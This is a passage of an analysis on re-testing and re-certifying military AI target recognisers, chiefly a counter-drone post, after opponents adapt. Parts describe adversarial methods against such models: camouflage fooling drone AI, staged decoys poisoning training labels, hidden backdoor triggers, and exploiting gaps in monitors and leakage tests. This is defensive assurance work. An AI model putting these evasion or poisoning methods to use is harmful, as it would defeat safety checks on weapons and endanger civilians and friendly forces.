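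Zhang and colleagues also show how to make better use of a few confirmed outcomes. A second model reviews many recordings and estimates how often the fielded model failed. The team then corrects this estimate using recordings with confirmed outcomes. Suppose the second model finds an 8% failure rate in 1,000 unconfirmed recordings. In 100 confirmed recordings, it finds 7%, but the true rate is 10%. It therefore underestimates the rate by three percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 11%. The more accurate the second model's judgements are, the fewer confirmed outcomes the team needs. But the confirmed recordings still have to be a fair sample, which is hard to get in combat.

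*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) shows how slowly monitoring can detect a small, hidden shift. It studies selective prediction, in which software answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. Certification here means statistical evidence that at least a target share of the answers, in this case 90%, are right. The study used a model that sorts users' requests by intent and created conditional shifts by turning a fraction of its confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests. The monitor checked two signals at 40 points and was given the correct answers for 5% of traffic. It caught only 11.3% of shifts of size 2.5% within 2,000 probes.

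The researchers used civilian data from public benchmarks and introduced the errors themselves, so the 11.3% figure does not predict results for a drone recogniser. A monitor with more correct answers to check against would do better, but a military team is unlikely to have more of them than a software company does, and its opponent may be trying to hide the shift.

### Which response suits which shift

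While engineers prepare an update, a force can use several quicker responses. Some change how a certified system behaves, so they may need approval too.

**Narrowing the permitted use** helps mainly when the model's failures cluster in conditions the crew can recognise. If the post's model misses the new drone only on the infrared camera, the commander can stop relying on it at night and keep using it during the day, but only if the post has another way to find drones in the dark.

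**Raising the threshold for action** means requiring a higher confidence score before the system acts. This is the right response when the model is mistaking harmless objects for targets but its correct answers still tend to score higher than its errors. It also makes the system miss more targets. The post's problem is missed drones, so it should consider lowering the threshold for sounding an alarm while leaving the threshold for firing unchanged. The National Academies similarly say that targeting may call for few false detections, while surveillance may call for few misses.

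Priye and colleagues measured how much a stricter threshold reduces the share of requests the software answers. After a 5% conditional shift, they used newly labeled data to set new thresholds. This brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3%, but the software answered only about 52% of requests. After a 10% shift, no threshold met the target, and the software stopped answering.

They also tested a new mix of known types by raising to 30% the share of requests that the software was not designed to handle. The share of correct answers fell to 75.3%. Adjusting the old test data to match the new mix brought it back to 93.5%, with 45.5% of requests answered. When they estimated the new mix, the share of correct answers reached only 86.7%, below the target. A force that knows the mix the opponent is now flying can therefore fix some errors without retraining, but it shouldn't rely on a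 rough estimate.

**Handing more decisions to people** is right when they can detect things the model can't and have time to check. Suppose the post tracks 400 objects a night and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one the model can't handle confidently. The checks take 20 minutes if the model handles 90% of the objects, but 96 minutes if it handles only 52%, and most of them may fall within a single raid.

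Human review is well suited to the striped trucks because, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), experts doubt that the paint is meant to hide them from people. Operators of the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses, can confirm or adjust the targets its software picks out, so they can reject a wrong one. But they can find a truck the software missed only if they also watch the raw video. An operator also can't see whether a Gerbera drone has explosives inside.

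**Returning to an earlier version** is right when performance fell just after the force's own update, or when the team suspects somebody tampered with the training data. It rarely helps against a new opponent design, since the earlier model was trained on even older recordings. The team should test the earlier version on recent inputs before relying on it, because the opponent may have changed other things since the force retired it.

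**Changing tactics or sensors** is the answer when the inputs lack the information needed for the decision. Radar can't distinguish armed Shahed-type drones from unarmed ones, so Ukraine has to try to stop them all, according to Associated Press reporting that Ukrinform relayed. Retraining on the same radar data wouldn't change that. A force can look for a sensor that can tell the drones apart, or make it cheaper to shoot everything down. An additional sensor may also help with the striped trucks. An analyst in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the paint's effect depends partly on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature.

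**Updating the model** makes sense when the inputs contain the necessary information, the team has enough recordings it can trust, and the opponent's change is likely to last longer than the update takes to make. Paint may not meet the last condition. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says that developers would need to retrain on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern again. Training on many invented patterns as well as the current one might keep the update useful for longer. An update makes more sense for the new airframe, because an opponent needs much longer to redesign a drone than to repaint a truck.

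### When the opponent wants an update

An opponent can make a visible change just to provoke a reaction. Russia has fitted imitation missiles to some Shahed drones, which could lead defenders to waste resources on them, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. Similarly, a few painted trucks could lead a software team to waste effort responding to them, at almost no cost to the opponent.

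Suppose 2% of trucks have stripes, and a model misses 60% of those and 5% of plain ones, for an overall miss rate of 6.1%. An update cuts misses on striped trucks to 5% but raises misses on plain trucks to 6.2%. The overall rate is now about 6.2%, slightly worse than before. But if the opponent later paints stripes on half its trucks, the old model's miss rate will be 32.5%. A sensible compromise is to prepare and test the update now, but field it only if the share of striped trucks passes an agreed level.

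The opponent could also stage scenes that end up in the training data. Russian forces have been placing conspicuous dummy launchers near well-concealed real ones, according to Defense Express (*russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, December 2026). Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, describes mannequins in trenches. If analysts label the dummies as real and add them to the training data, the model learns to identify dummies as real targets. The National Academies warn of a subtler attack, in which the labels are correct but the data contain a hidden pattern that the opponent can later use to trigger an error. They consider it impractical to test for every possible trigger, so the team has to control what goes into the training data.

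In May 2025, US agencies including the National Security Agency and the FBI issued joint guidance with international partners on securing AI data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence companies and owners of national security systems, among others. The guidance covers weaknesses in the data supply chain, malicious changes to data, and drift, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases best practices for AI data security* lists tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions among its recommendations. For each recording, a team would want to know which sensor made it, when and where, who labelled it, and who has changed it since.

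These records make it harder to slip in a forged or altered file, but they can't show that the scene in front of the camera was genuine. An authentic recording of a dummy launcher would pass every check. Labels therefore need supporting evidence that is harder to stage, such as wreckage or data from a second type of sensor. The team can also limit how much of the training data comes from any one raid or location, and compare models trained with and without a suspicious batch.

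The National Academies recommend keeping training and test data on networks separate from operational systems, but acknowledge that this conflicts with near-real-time updates from field data. Careful checks slow the response, but a contaminated update can leave a force worse off than a late one.

The test data need protection as well. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The set must include examples unlike those used in training and is expected to grow over time. But if the post's recordings of the new airframe all come from two nights of flights, splitting them between training and testing doesn't make the test independent. Anything the opponent staged on those nights would be in both sets, and the updated model could pass its test because it had learned the deception.

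## Sorting updates by how much evidence and approval they reopen

The team at the air-defence post has decided that the new airframe requires a retrained model. Before booking any tests, the team has to work out which of the old model's test results still apply to the new model. It can limit testing to whatever it can't show still holds, but if no results carry over, it faces all 21 days of testing in the original timetable.

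### Impact analysis

The usual engineering method for this is *impact analysis*. It starts from an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough to field in particular conditions. The team then takes four steps:

1. List every claim about safety and performance that the approval relied on.
2. Write down the evidence for each claim and the assumptions that connect the two.
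3. Mark each claim whose evidence or assumptions the change could affect.
4. Repeat the tests behind the marked claims, and record why the others still stand.

For the post, the list might look like this (the claims and durations are invented):

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Days to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses at most 5% of drones | Test on independent recordings | The mix of drones resembles the test | 8 |
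| It mistakes at most one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a drone | Recordings of friendly flights | Friendly types and routes are the same | 7 |
| It raises an alarm within two seconds | Timing runs on the post's computer | The model and computer are the same size and type | 1 |
| The guns cannot fire without an operator's confirmation | Code review and a trial with the real controls | The firing code is separate from the model | 3 |
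| The software has no known security flaws | Security scan | The files and libraries are the same | 2 |

If engineers only redesign the alarm screen, the new code could still slow the alarm or bring in a flawed library, so the team repeats the timing runs and the security scan, which takes three days. Retraining the model reopens every claim except the one about the firing controls, and the tests take 18 days. The response time falls from 30 days to 27. If the opponent changes its drones every 90 days, exposure falls from 33% to 30%. Impact analysis saves little time on retraining because the slowest tests measure what the model recognises.

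The assumptions column matters even when the software has not changed. The new airframe undermined the first claim on the day it appeared, weeks before anyone retrained the model. The team should therefore repeat the analysis whenever it logs a new opponent change, as well as when engineers propose an update.

The list should also include what the crew knows. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Directive 3000.09 requires periodically reviewed training and doctrine that help operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. Suppose the crew has learned to double-check anything the old model calls a large bird. If the retrained model instead makes mistakes on small, slow objects, the crew will keep double-checking the wrong things until somebody tells them about the change.

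### Why a retrained network is harder to divide

In well-structured software, engineers can trace which parts use which. If the alarm screen never sends anything to the firing controls, a change to the screen can't alter when the guns fire. Tracing can miss connections, such as when two programs share memory or compete for the same processor, but engineers can look for these.

A neural network has no such divisions between the things it recognises. Most of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, contribute to many different answers. Retraining it on the new airframe therefore changes weights that also help it recognise old drones, birds and friendly aircraft. Nobody can tell from the new weights which answers have stayed the same. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, which sets rules for operational and live-fire testing of AI, warns that even repeating the training on identical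 data may produce a different model.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured how far the effects of updates spread in language models. They trained models to change their behaviour on one subject or under one policy, then compared the models' old and new answers to multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. Many of the updates used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Only about 7% to 36% of the answers that changed were in the area the update was supposed to affect.

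Average accuracy can hide this. One medical update raised accuracy on questions outside medicine by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of those answers switched between right and wrong. So about 4.4% must have gone from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. A case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a *negative flip*. If most of a drone recogniser's negative flips involved one type of drone, an opponent could exploit that weakness, as in the 20-type example.

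These percentages come from language models answering questions and don't predict what will happen to a drone recogniser. But in both kinds of model, the cause is that the same weights serve many purposes. Until the team has tested the retrained model on the old drones, it should assume some of the answers have changed.

Engineers can limit the consequences by putting clear boundaries around the model. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend writing a contract for each boundary, stating the conditions a component needs and the properties its outputs should have. At the post, the software that ranks targets might rely on the recogniser being right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. A retrained model could send its answers in the same format but be right only 70% of the time at that score. The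 ranking software would still run but would rank the targets badly. A short test can catch this if the contract covers the meaning of the score as well as its format.

The team can also leave the old model unchanged, train a small second detector for the new airframe, and have the alarm sound if either one finds a drone. Every drone that set off the alarm before will still set it off, so the old evidence about misses on the old types remains valid. The team needs to test the second detector on the new airframe, check that it doesn't react to friendly aircraft, and repeat the timing and security checks. If the test on the new airframe takes three days, the total is 13 days instead of 18.

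This design produces more false alarms, because a second detector can only add to them. If each added detector reacts to 0.5% of birds, ten could together react to up to 5%, and a crew that gets too many alarms may start to ignore them. The design is a good stopgap for a few months, but the team should then combine the detectors into one properly tested model.

### Five classes of change

Working through the whole analysis for every update takes time, so a programme can agree in advance on classes of change and the tests that go with them:

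| Change | What it can disturb | Tests it should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New entry in a threat data file | Objects or signals that resemble the new entry | Compare the entry with all the others. Replay the new threat and its closest neighbours, including friendly ones. Load the file on the real equipment. |
| New decision threshold | The balance between misses and false alarms | Recalculate both rates from saved scores. Repeat on recent recordings. Check the crew's workload. |
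| Fine-tuning an existing model | Potentially any answer | Compare the old and new models on every type in the test set. Test the new threat on recordings the developers have never seen. Repeat the timing, confidence and security checks. |
| Full retraining from scratch | Any answer, with less reason to expect the old ones to survive | All the tests for fine-tuning, plus a fresh independent sample, red-team attacks and a trial with crews |
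| New architecture, sensor or use | Performance, timing, safety and possibly legality | Full qualification, with new safety and legal reviews |

Changing the alarm threshold reopens little evidence because the model's scores stay the same. Suppose the original test included 1,000 drones and 4,000 birds, and the alarm sounds at a score of 0.8. The model missed 50 drones and raised false alarms on 40 birds. Of the missed drones, 30 scored between 0.6 and 0.8, as did another 120 birds. If the team lowers the threshold to 0.6, misses fall from 5% to 2% and false alarms rise from 1% to 4%. A team that kept the scores can calculate this in minutes without flying any drones. The calculation applies only to types that were in the test, so the team still needs recent recordings of the new airframe.

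Even changes that look small need a class. Engineers often compress a model or convert it to another format to fit it onto a smaller computer. This alters the model's arithmetic and can alter its answers. Manual 5000.101 tells testers to consider these effects when the same model goes onto different platforms. A sensible rule is to treat compression like fine-tuning.

An update's class describes how much engineers have changed, not how much harm a mistake could do, so the programme also has to consider what the system's output controls. A wrong entry in a threat file could label an airliner's radar as hostile, and a lower threshold for firing could be more dangerous than a completely retrained alarm.

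*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) proposes sorting military AI by that second measure. Administrative tools such as chatbots would get a 72-hour automated check. Models that support missions, such as logistics planners, would get a 15-day review when one service adopts a model that another has already certified. Weapons, targeting and other safety-critical systems would need a full assurance case. This scheme alone would not help the post much. If the post's recogniser sends data to the guns, it belongs in the slowest tier, and the tiers don't distinguish a new threshold from a new network. A programme should use the tier to decide how demanding each test must be, and the class of change to decide which tests to repeat.

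Small changes also add up. If each of four fine-tunings alters up to 5% of the answers it was supposed to leave alone, the fourth version could differ from the certified model on up to 20% of them, even though each step would look acceptable compared with the one before. The team should compare every candidate with both its immediate predecessor and the last fully qualified version, and repeat full qualification when the total change reaches an agreed limit.

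### Change envelopes

A *change envelope* is a set of changes, agreed in advance, that a force may release after a fixed, shorter set of tests. Officials work through the difficult questions before the opponent adapts, while they have time to debate them. Electronic warfare, medical software and language models each have a version of this idea, with different assumptions.

**Electronic warfare reprogramming.** A radar warning receiver shows a pilot which radars are tracking the aircraft. It measures features of the pulses it receives, such as their frequency, length and spacing, and looks them up in a library of known radars. Air forces keep this library in a mission data file, separate from the flight software that measures and matches the pulses. When an opponent's radar starts using a new frequency, specialists edit the file, test it against simulated signals in a laboratory and send it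 to the squadrons. They don't change the flight software, so its certification remains valid.

Adding or widening an entry can still cause errors. Suppose the library lists a hostile radar at 9.0 to 9.2 GHz and a civilian weather radar at 9.3 to 9.4 GHz. If the specialists widen the hostile entry to 9.4 GHz, the receiver may start to report weather radars as threats. A computer can find this overlap by comparing the changed entry with every other one, even if there are thousands, but nobody can check a neural network's weights this way.

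The method assumes that the flight software handles any valid file correctly, and that specialists can describe the new threat using features the software already measures. If a new radar differs from known ones only in a feature that the receiver doesn't record, someone has to change the software or the hardware. The method also assumes that someone has already seen the new signal, but militaries keep some radar modes in reserve for wartime. According to their wing commander, US F-35s flying near Ukraine in 2022 failed to identify a Russian-made SA-20 air-defence system, possibly because it was using such a mode.

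Separating the data doesn't guarantee fast updates either. The Pentagon's test office reported in the 2010s that building and testing a complete set of F-35 mission data took more than a year. Editing one entry is much quicker, but a force can do it in days only if the laboratory, simulators and trained staff are already in place.

Some image recognisers allow a similar split. The network converts each picture into a list of numbers and compares the list with stored examples. To add a drone, engineers store examples of it and leave the network unchanged. An object's label can then change only if one of the new examples is its closest match. This works if the existing network already distinguishes the new airframe from a bird, which the post's model often doesn't.

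The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve future changes to a device's AI software when it approves the device itself. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will collect data, retrain and test, and assesses the risks. If an update follows the plan and passes its tests, the company can release it without a new submission to the FDA. For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from another brand of scanner, provided the new version still finds at least 95% of strokes in a specified test. The plan couldn't cover turning the product into a cancer detector, because that would be a new use.

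For this to work, the company has to foresee the kinds of change it will need and get enough representative data to test them. A hospital can usually find out later whether a patient had a stroke. Scanner manufacturers have no reason to produce images that defeat the software, but the opponent in the post designs drones to do that.

A similar plan could still help the post by letting it use a model retrained on any new fixed-wing drone after seven days of agreed tests, provided the sensors, network and alarm stayed the same. That would give the post the 16-day response described earlier and cut its exposure from 33% to 18%. The tests would have to include the old drones and friendly aircraft, since retraining could affect how the model handles both.

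Officials should define the envelope mainly by what stays fixed on their own side, such as the sensors, the permitted targets and the operator's role. If they define it by today's threats, for example "propeller drones slower than 300 km/h", the first jet-powered drone will fall outside it. They should also keep the details secret, because an opponent who knows which updates the force can release quickly has a reason to adapt in ways those updates can't counter.

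**Declared regions for model updates.** Usama and Qadir propose an envelope that limits where a model's behaviour may change, rather than which kinds of engineering work are permitted. Before training, developers describe the region of inputs the update is meant to affect and publish a digital fingerprint of the description so that they can't redraw the region later. After training, they run the old and new models side by side on real inputs. The share of decisions that differ outside the declared region is the *leakage*, and the update passes if a statistical test shows that leakage is below a limit such as 5%.

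The test only checks whether the two models disagree, not which is right, so it suits a force that has thousands of recordings but few confirmed outcomes. The team can also check the result after every recording without weakening the guarantee. Under one of the proposal's formulas, with a 5% limit and a 5% chance of wrongly passing an update, a model needs 158 recordings from outside the region if none of its decisions differ, and about 600 if 2% do. The post tracks 400 objects a night, so it might collect enough in two or three nights.

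A limit on changes across all inputs would be less useful, because an update is supposed to change some decisions. In one of the experiments, the declared region held 8.9% of the inputs, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions inside it. Those changes alone amounted to about 2.1% of all decisions, so an overall limit of 2% would have rejected the update even with no leakage.

Standard updates leaked too much to pass. Developers cut leakage three- to sevenfold for several kinds of update by also training the new model to copy the old one's decisions on a wide range of inputs, a method called anchoring. Those updates could then meet the 5% limit after a few hundred to a few thousand recordings. With anchoring, one of the two main models lost part of a small improvement in medicine. A military team would have to measure this trade-off, because the new airframe may be hard to learn without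 disturbing nearby answers.

The proposal assumes that the test recordings are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive later, which is a serious gap when an opponent can choose those inputs. Suppose one old type of drone makes up 4% of the inputs outside the declared region, and the update gets every one of them wrong. Leakage is only 4%, so the update passes. An opponent who discovers this will fly that drone all the time. Usama and Qadir saw something similar in one experiment, where an update looked well contained on average but changed every decision in one group of inputs.

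The team can protect itself by applying the limit to each type separately. With 20 old types, it would need at least 158 recordings of each, or 3,160 in total, and more if any decisions differed. Recordings of rare types would take a long time to collect from live traffic, so the team would have to fly captured or copied drones itself.

Defining the region is also harder for images than for text. The team can declare the region to be "all pictures of the new airframe", but then needs a way to identify those pictures, which the old model does badly. A separate rule based on radar speed or wing size might work. The method fails for open-ended text. Processing requests in different groups changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's chat responses, so no version passed. A force therefore can't use this kind of certificate for an assistant that writes intelligence summaries.

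### What current rules require after a change

Manual 5000.101, in force since December 2024, has the most detailed US requirements for retesting military AI. Programme managers must plan for the period after fielding and name the criteria that will trigger new operational or live-fire testing. Test plans must state when and how often developers train the model, what regression tests follow (to check that what worked before still works), and how changes in performance relate to earlier results. The manual also asks testers to automate as much as they can and to support a return to earlier versions or safer modes if problems appear.

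The manual doesn't supply the criteria, so two programmes could reasonably choose different ones. For the post, the plan might require new tests after any change to the model's weights, after the addition of a sensor, or when a type of object absent from the original test makes up more than 5% of those tracked. A programme that writes only "significant changes" will have to settle what that means later, when it has the least time to do so.

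The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces text or images. The department intends to add both when test methods mature. The manual covers the post's recogniser, but it may not cover a drone that learned its manoeuvres in simulation, and it would not cover a chatbot that helps officers plan raids. Teams working on such systems should agree on retesting rules with their test authority before fielding, because they can't rely on this manual.

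The January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 also applies to weapons with autonomous functions. It requires testing of changes made after initial operational testing, to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features, and calls for automated regression tests where feasible. A new operating state needs separate tests. The system may also need another senior review, in which top officials decide whether to accept the risk of an autonomous weapon. This applies if the system differs substantially from what officials approved, for example in its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures.

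That last list partly answers a question from an earlier CSIS commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which urged the Pentagon to define how senior review would handle retrained models. The 2023 text makes clear that a new algorithm can matter but doesn't specify how different it has to be, and the autumn 2026 counter-drone memorandum doesn't settle the question either. Past cases offer little help because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

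The directive may also change soon, since the deadline for the update ordered in June passed on 3 September. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing about what the update should contain in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and no new text appears to have been publicly announced since.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked what would offset the risks if the revision compressed testing. Gallego (2026) warns that an opponent could manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident so that a host country restricts US access to its bases or airspace. This affects the choice of regression tests. A team in a hurry will naturally test whether the updated system recognises the new enemy drone, but an opponent with this aim would look for friendly or civilian aircraft that the update causes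 the system to misidentify.

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI that covers a system's whole life, including after fielding. It works alongside the ministry's older safety rules, which require a team to update a system's safety case as the system changes. A British team with a retrained model would therefore start from the existing case and revise the parts that no longer hold, much as in the impact analysis above. How much testing this takes is still largely a matter of judgement.

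For the duration of the war, Ukraine is letting manufacturers get permission for troops to use new drones without first going through the full state trials required for formal adoption into service. This is a sensible response to an opponent who changes every few months, but it mainly speeds up the first approval. If a manufacturer then changes the recognition software every few weeks, somebody still has to decide whether each new version is close enough to the one the military tried.

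International law also requires some weapons reviews. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, states that have joined the protocol must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined, but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Article 36 doesn't mention software updates, but the International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2006 guide to these reviews, includes weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review. Read literally, this could cover every update, so states have to decide which modifications are large enough to require a new review.

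### Is a retrained model a material change?

A change is *material* if the existing approval no longer covers the system. Rules also use terms such as "substantial" or "significant" for this. If retraining counts as material, the team has to go back to the officials who approved the original model. Otherwise, the team can proceed under the existing approval with whatever tests its plan requires.

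There is a good argument for treating every retrained model as a material change. Officials approved the old model because of how it behaved in tests, and the new one may behave differently in any situation. The leakage experiments show that even a narrow update can alter many unrelated decisions, and an opponent may already be looking for errors the developers didn't expect. Developers under pressure also have a motive to call a change minor, and a rule without exceptions removes that temptation.

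The argument against repeating the legal review for each update is that approvals cover more than a set of weights. At the post, the retrained model has the same purpose, sensors, operators and limits on firing. A lawyer who asked whether the post may use guns against uncrewed drones would probably reach the same answer for both versions. If a legal review takes 10 days and has to follow the tests, a 16-day update becomes a 26-day one. Against an opponent who changes every 90 days, the post would then be exposed 29% of the time instead of 18%. A team facing this delay for each update might update less often and leave a failing model in service for longer.

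Both sides have a point because they are thinking of different approvals. For performance testing, retraining should count as a material change until the people who want to release the update produce evidence that it isn't, since nobody can infer this from the size of the change. For legal review, it is more useful to ask whether the update adds a new kind of target, moves the system to a place with more civilians, reduces the operator's role, or makes the system's effects harder to predict.

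The amount of testing an update needs doesn't determine whether it needs a new legal review. Retraining the post's model on another uncrewed airframe needs extensive performance tests but probably no new legal review. Retraining it to engage light aircraft with pilots on board needs a legal review even if the model still recognises every old drone. Test results can also send an update back for legal review. If the new model mistakes civilian aircraft for drones five times as often as the old one, that raises a legal question even though the model's purpose hasn't changed.

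A programme can write this into its envelope. Lawyers would review the envelope once and identify the facts their opinion depends on, such as "uncrewed targets only" and "no more than one friendly or civilian aircraft in 1,000 mistaken for a drone". An update that stayed within those limits could go ahead, and the lawyers would receive a copy of the results. An update that breached one would wait until the lawyers had reviewed it. Someone would have to check every limit after each update, which is a reason to choose only a few and make them easy to test.

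### Automating the evidence

Much of the delay in repeating an assurance case is clerical. Engineers search for old test reports, work out which software version each one describes, and rewrite documents for reviewers. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme in 2019 to reduce this work. ARCOS aimed to have computers collect and organise evidence about software and help reviewers judge whether the risk is acceptable.

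The Evidential Tool Bus, developed at the research institute SRI International, supports impact analysis by recording dependencies in a form that a computer can follow. Engineers write rules that specify which results support which claim. For example, a rule might support the claim that the alarm is fast enough if a particular timing program reports less than two seconds for the current model file on the post's computer. The software runs the necessary tools and records the claim together with the exact files behind it. When a file changes, claims that relied on the old version lose their support, and the software can identify which tools it needs to run again.

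A retrained model would need a long list of tests, many of which could run overnight. Suppose 6 of the post's 18 days of testing are computing and paperwork, and the other 12 are flights, labelling and human review. If automation cuts the six days to one, testing takes 13 days and the whole response takes 22. Exposure against the 90-day opponent falls from 30% to 24%. To reduce exposure further, the team would have to do some of the slow physical work in advance, for example by recording friendly aircraft throughout the year.

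Courtney suggests a standard parts list for every model that could feed such a system. The list would record training data, training settings, components taken from other models, software libraries and security test results. A team that discovers a contaminated batch of recordings could then find every model trained on it. Without the list, the team might have to treat all its models as suspect.

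Automation is better at showing that a test ran on the right file than at showing that it was the right test. If nobody includes recordings of a certain drone, the software will still report that all the tests have passed. Formal methods, which check software with mathematical rigour, don't fill this gap. The Department of Defense (2025) recommends them as a complement to physical testing. Engineers could use them to prove that the guns never fire without an operator's confirmation, but not that the model recognises drones in general, because nobody can write a complete mathematical description of what a drone looks like on camera.

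Combining different kinds of evidence is also difficult. A proof about the firing controls, a 5% bound from recordings and a crew's opinion after a trial don't add up to a single number in any obvious way. Zheng and colleagues list combining evidence and certifying a system throughout its life among the open research problems. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) put a demonstration of incremental certification for defence systems in 2027 to 2029. They add that AI models may need updates within hours, while the hardware around them can stay in service for decades. A programme that needs to update a weapon this winter can automate its regression tests now, but it shouldn't schedule the update around certification tools that researchers have yet to demonstrate.

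Courtney points out that the US services have no common standard for sample sizes, statistical methods or attack tests in an assurance case. If the Air Force certifies a model, the Navy's testers don't have to accept or even read the case, however good the evidence is. Services that use the same drone recogniser should agree on the tests for each class of change before the first urgent update. Otherwise, each may spend 18 days answering the same questions.

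## Choosing tests when there is little time

After impact analysis, the air-defence post still needed 18 days to test its retrained model, and a change envelope could cut that to seven. Suppose this gives the test team 60 working hours and 40 drone flights. The team could use them all on the new airframe and never find out that the model now misses an old drone or sounds the alarm for friendly helicopters.

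### An order for the tests

One way to divide the budget is as follows (the figures are invented):

| Order | What the team tests | Hours | Flights | Result that stops the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catastrophic behaviour | 6 | 0 | A single case |
| 2 | The new threat | 8 | 10 | No clear improvement on the old model |
| 3 | Old threats | 8 | 4 | Much worse results on any type still in use |
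| 4 | Friendly and civilian objects | 10 | 6 | More mistakes than the approval allows |
| 5 | The model with the guns and crew | 12 | 8 | The crew can't act on the alarm in time |
| 6 | Testers who react to the model, and retests | 16 | 12 | A serious weakness that the old model lacks |

Catastrophic behaviour means anything that would be unacceptable even once, such as firing guns without confirmation, freezing during a large raid, or labelling a medical helicopter as a drone. Most checks for such behaviour run on recordings or in a laboratory, so they need no test flights.

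The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes system-theoretic process analysis, a way to list such failures. For each command or warning, analysts ask what happens if it doesn't come, comes when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong moment, or lasts too long or not long enough. At the post, an alarm that stops too soon might lead the gunners to lower their weapons while the drone is still coming.

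One team used this method before flight-testing an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had been through the mandatory safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. A full analysis would not fit into six hours, so the post should do one in advance and revisit only the parts the update affects.

The team tests the update against the new threat second because an update that doesn't help against it serves no purpose. Finding this out early also saves time, since the team can skip the later tests. Suppose replaying recordings of the new airframe takes two hours, a trial with the crew takes 12, and each has a 20% chance of rejecting the model. With the replay first, the team expects to spend 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6 hours. With the trial first, it expects to spend 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 13.6 hours.

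Old threats come next because the opponent probably still has them in stock. Friendly and civilian objects come after old threats because the first step has already covered the worst cases and the remaining tests need more recordings. The post may mistake only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a drone. If a system fires with little human review, the team should test friendly objects before old threats.

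The trial with the guns and crew comes after the tests of the model because it ties up the most people and the team would have to repeat it after any change to the model. That also makes it the easiest test to drop. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, write that programme offices and contractors sometimes accept a higher risk of failure in operation to protect their budget or schedule, especially when connecting one system to another.

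At every step, the team should report misses and false alarms separately. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI testing warns that overall accuracy can be useless when what matters is rare. If the post tracks 400 objects in a night and four are drones, a model that never sounds the alarm is 99% accurate.

### What the average hides

Suppose the team runs both models on the same 1,000 recordings. The old model gets 920 right and the new one gets 940 right, so accuracy rises from 92% to 94%. But 30 of the old model's successes are now failures:

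| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 890 | 30 | 920 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The new model fixed 50 errors and introduced 30 negative flips, for a net gain of 20. The average would be the same if it had fixed 20 errors and introduced none, or fixed all 80 and introduced 60.

Someone has to break down the 30 flips by type of object. Suppose the recordings cover 20 types, with 50 of each. If the flips are spread evenly, each type has one or two. But suppose 24 of them are small quadcopters, two are friendly helicopters and four are scattered among other types. If the old model recognised 46 of the 50 quadcopters and the new model fixed none of the old errors on this type, the new model recognises only 22. If an opponent switched to quadcopters, the new model would miss 56% of them, compared with 8% for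 the old one.

The new model mistook two friendly helicopters for drones in 50 recordings. A model that makes this mistake with only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 would make it two or more times in 50 recordings about 0.1% of the time, so the new model almost certainly breaks the limit in its approval. The team should reject it on this evidence, even though its average has improved.

If the only possible answers are "drone" and "not a drone", one of the models must be right whenever they disagree. Reviewers can therefore find the flips by checking only the 80 recordings on which the models disagree. Those checks miss the 30 recordings that both models get wrong, so they measure the effect of the update but not the failure rate.

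### Training a model to keep its old successes

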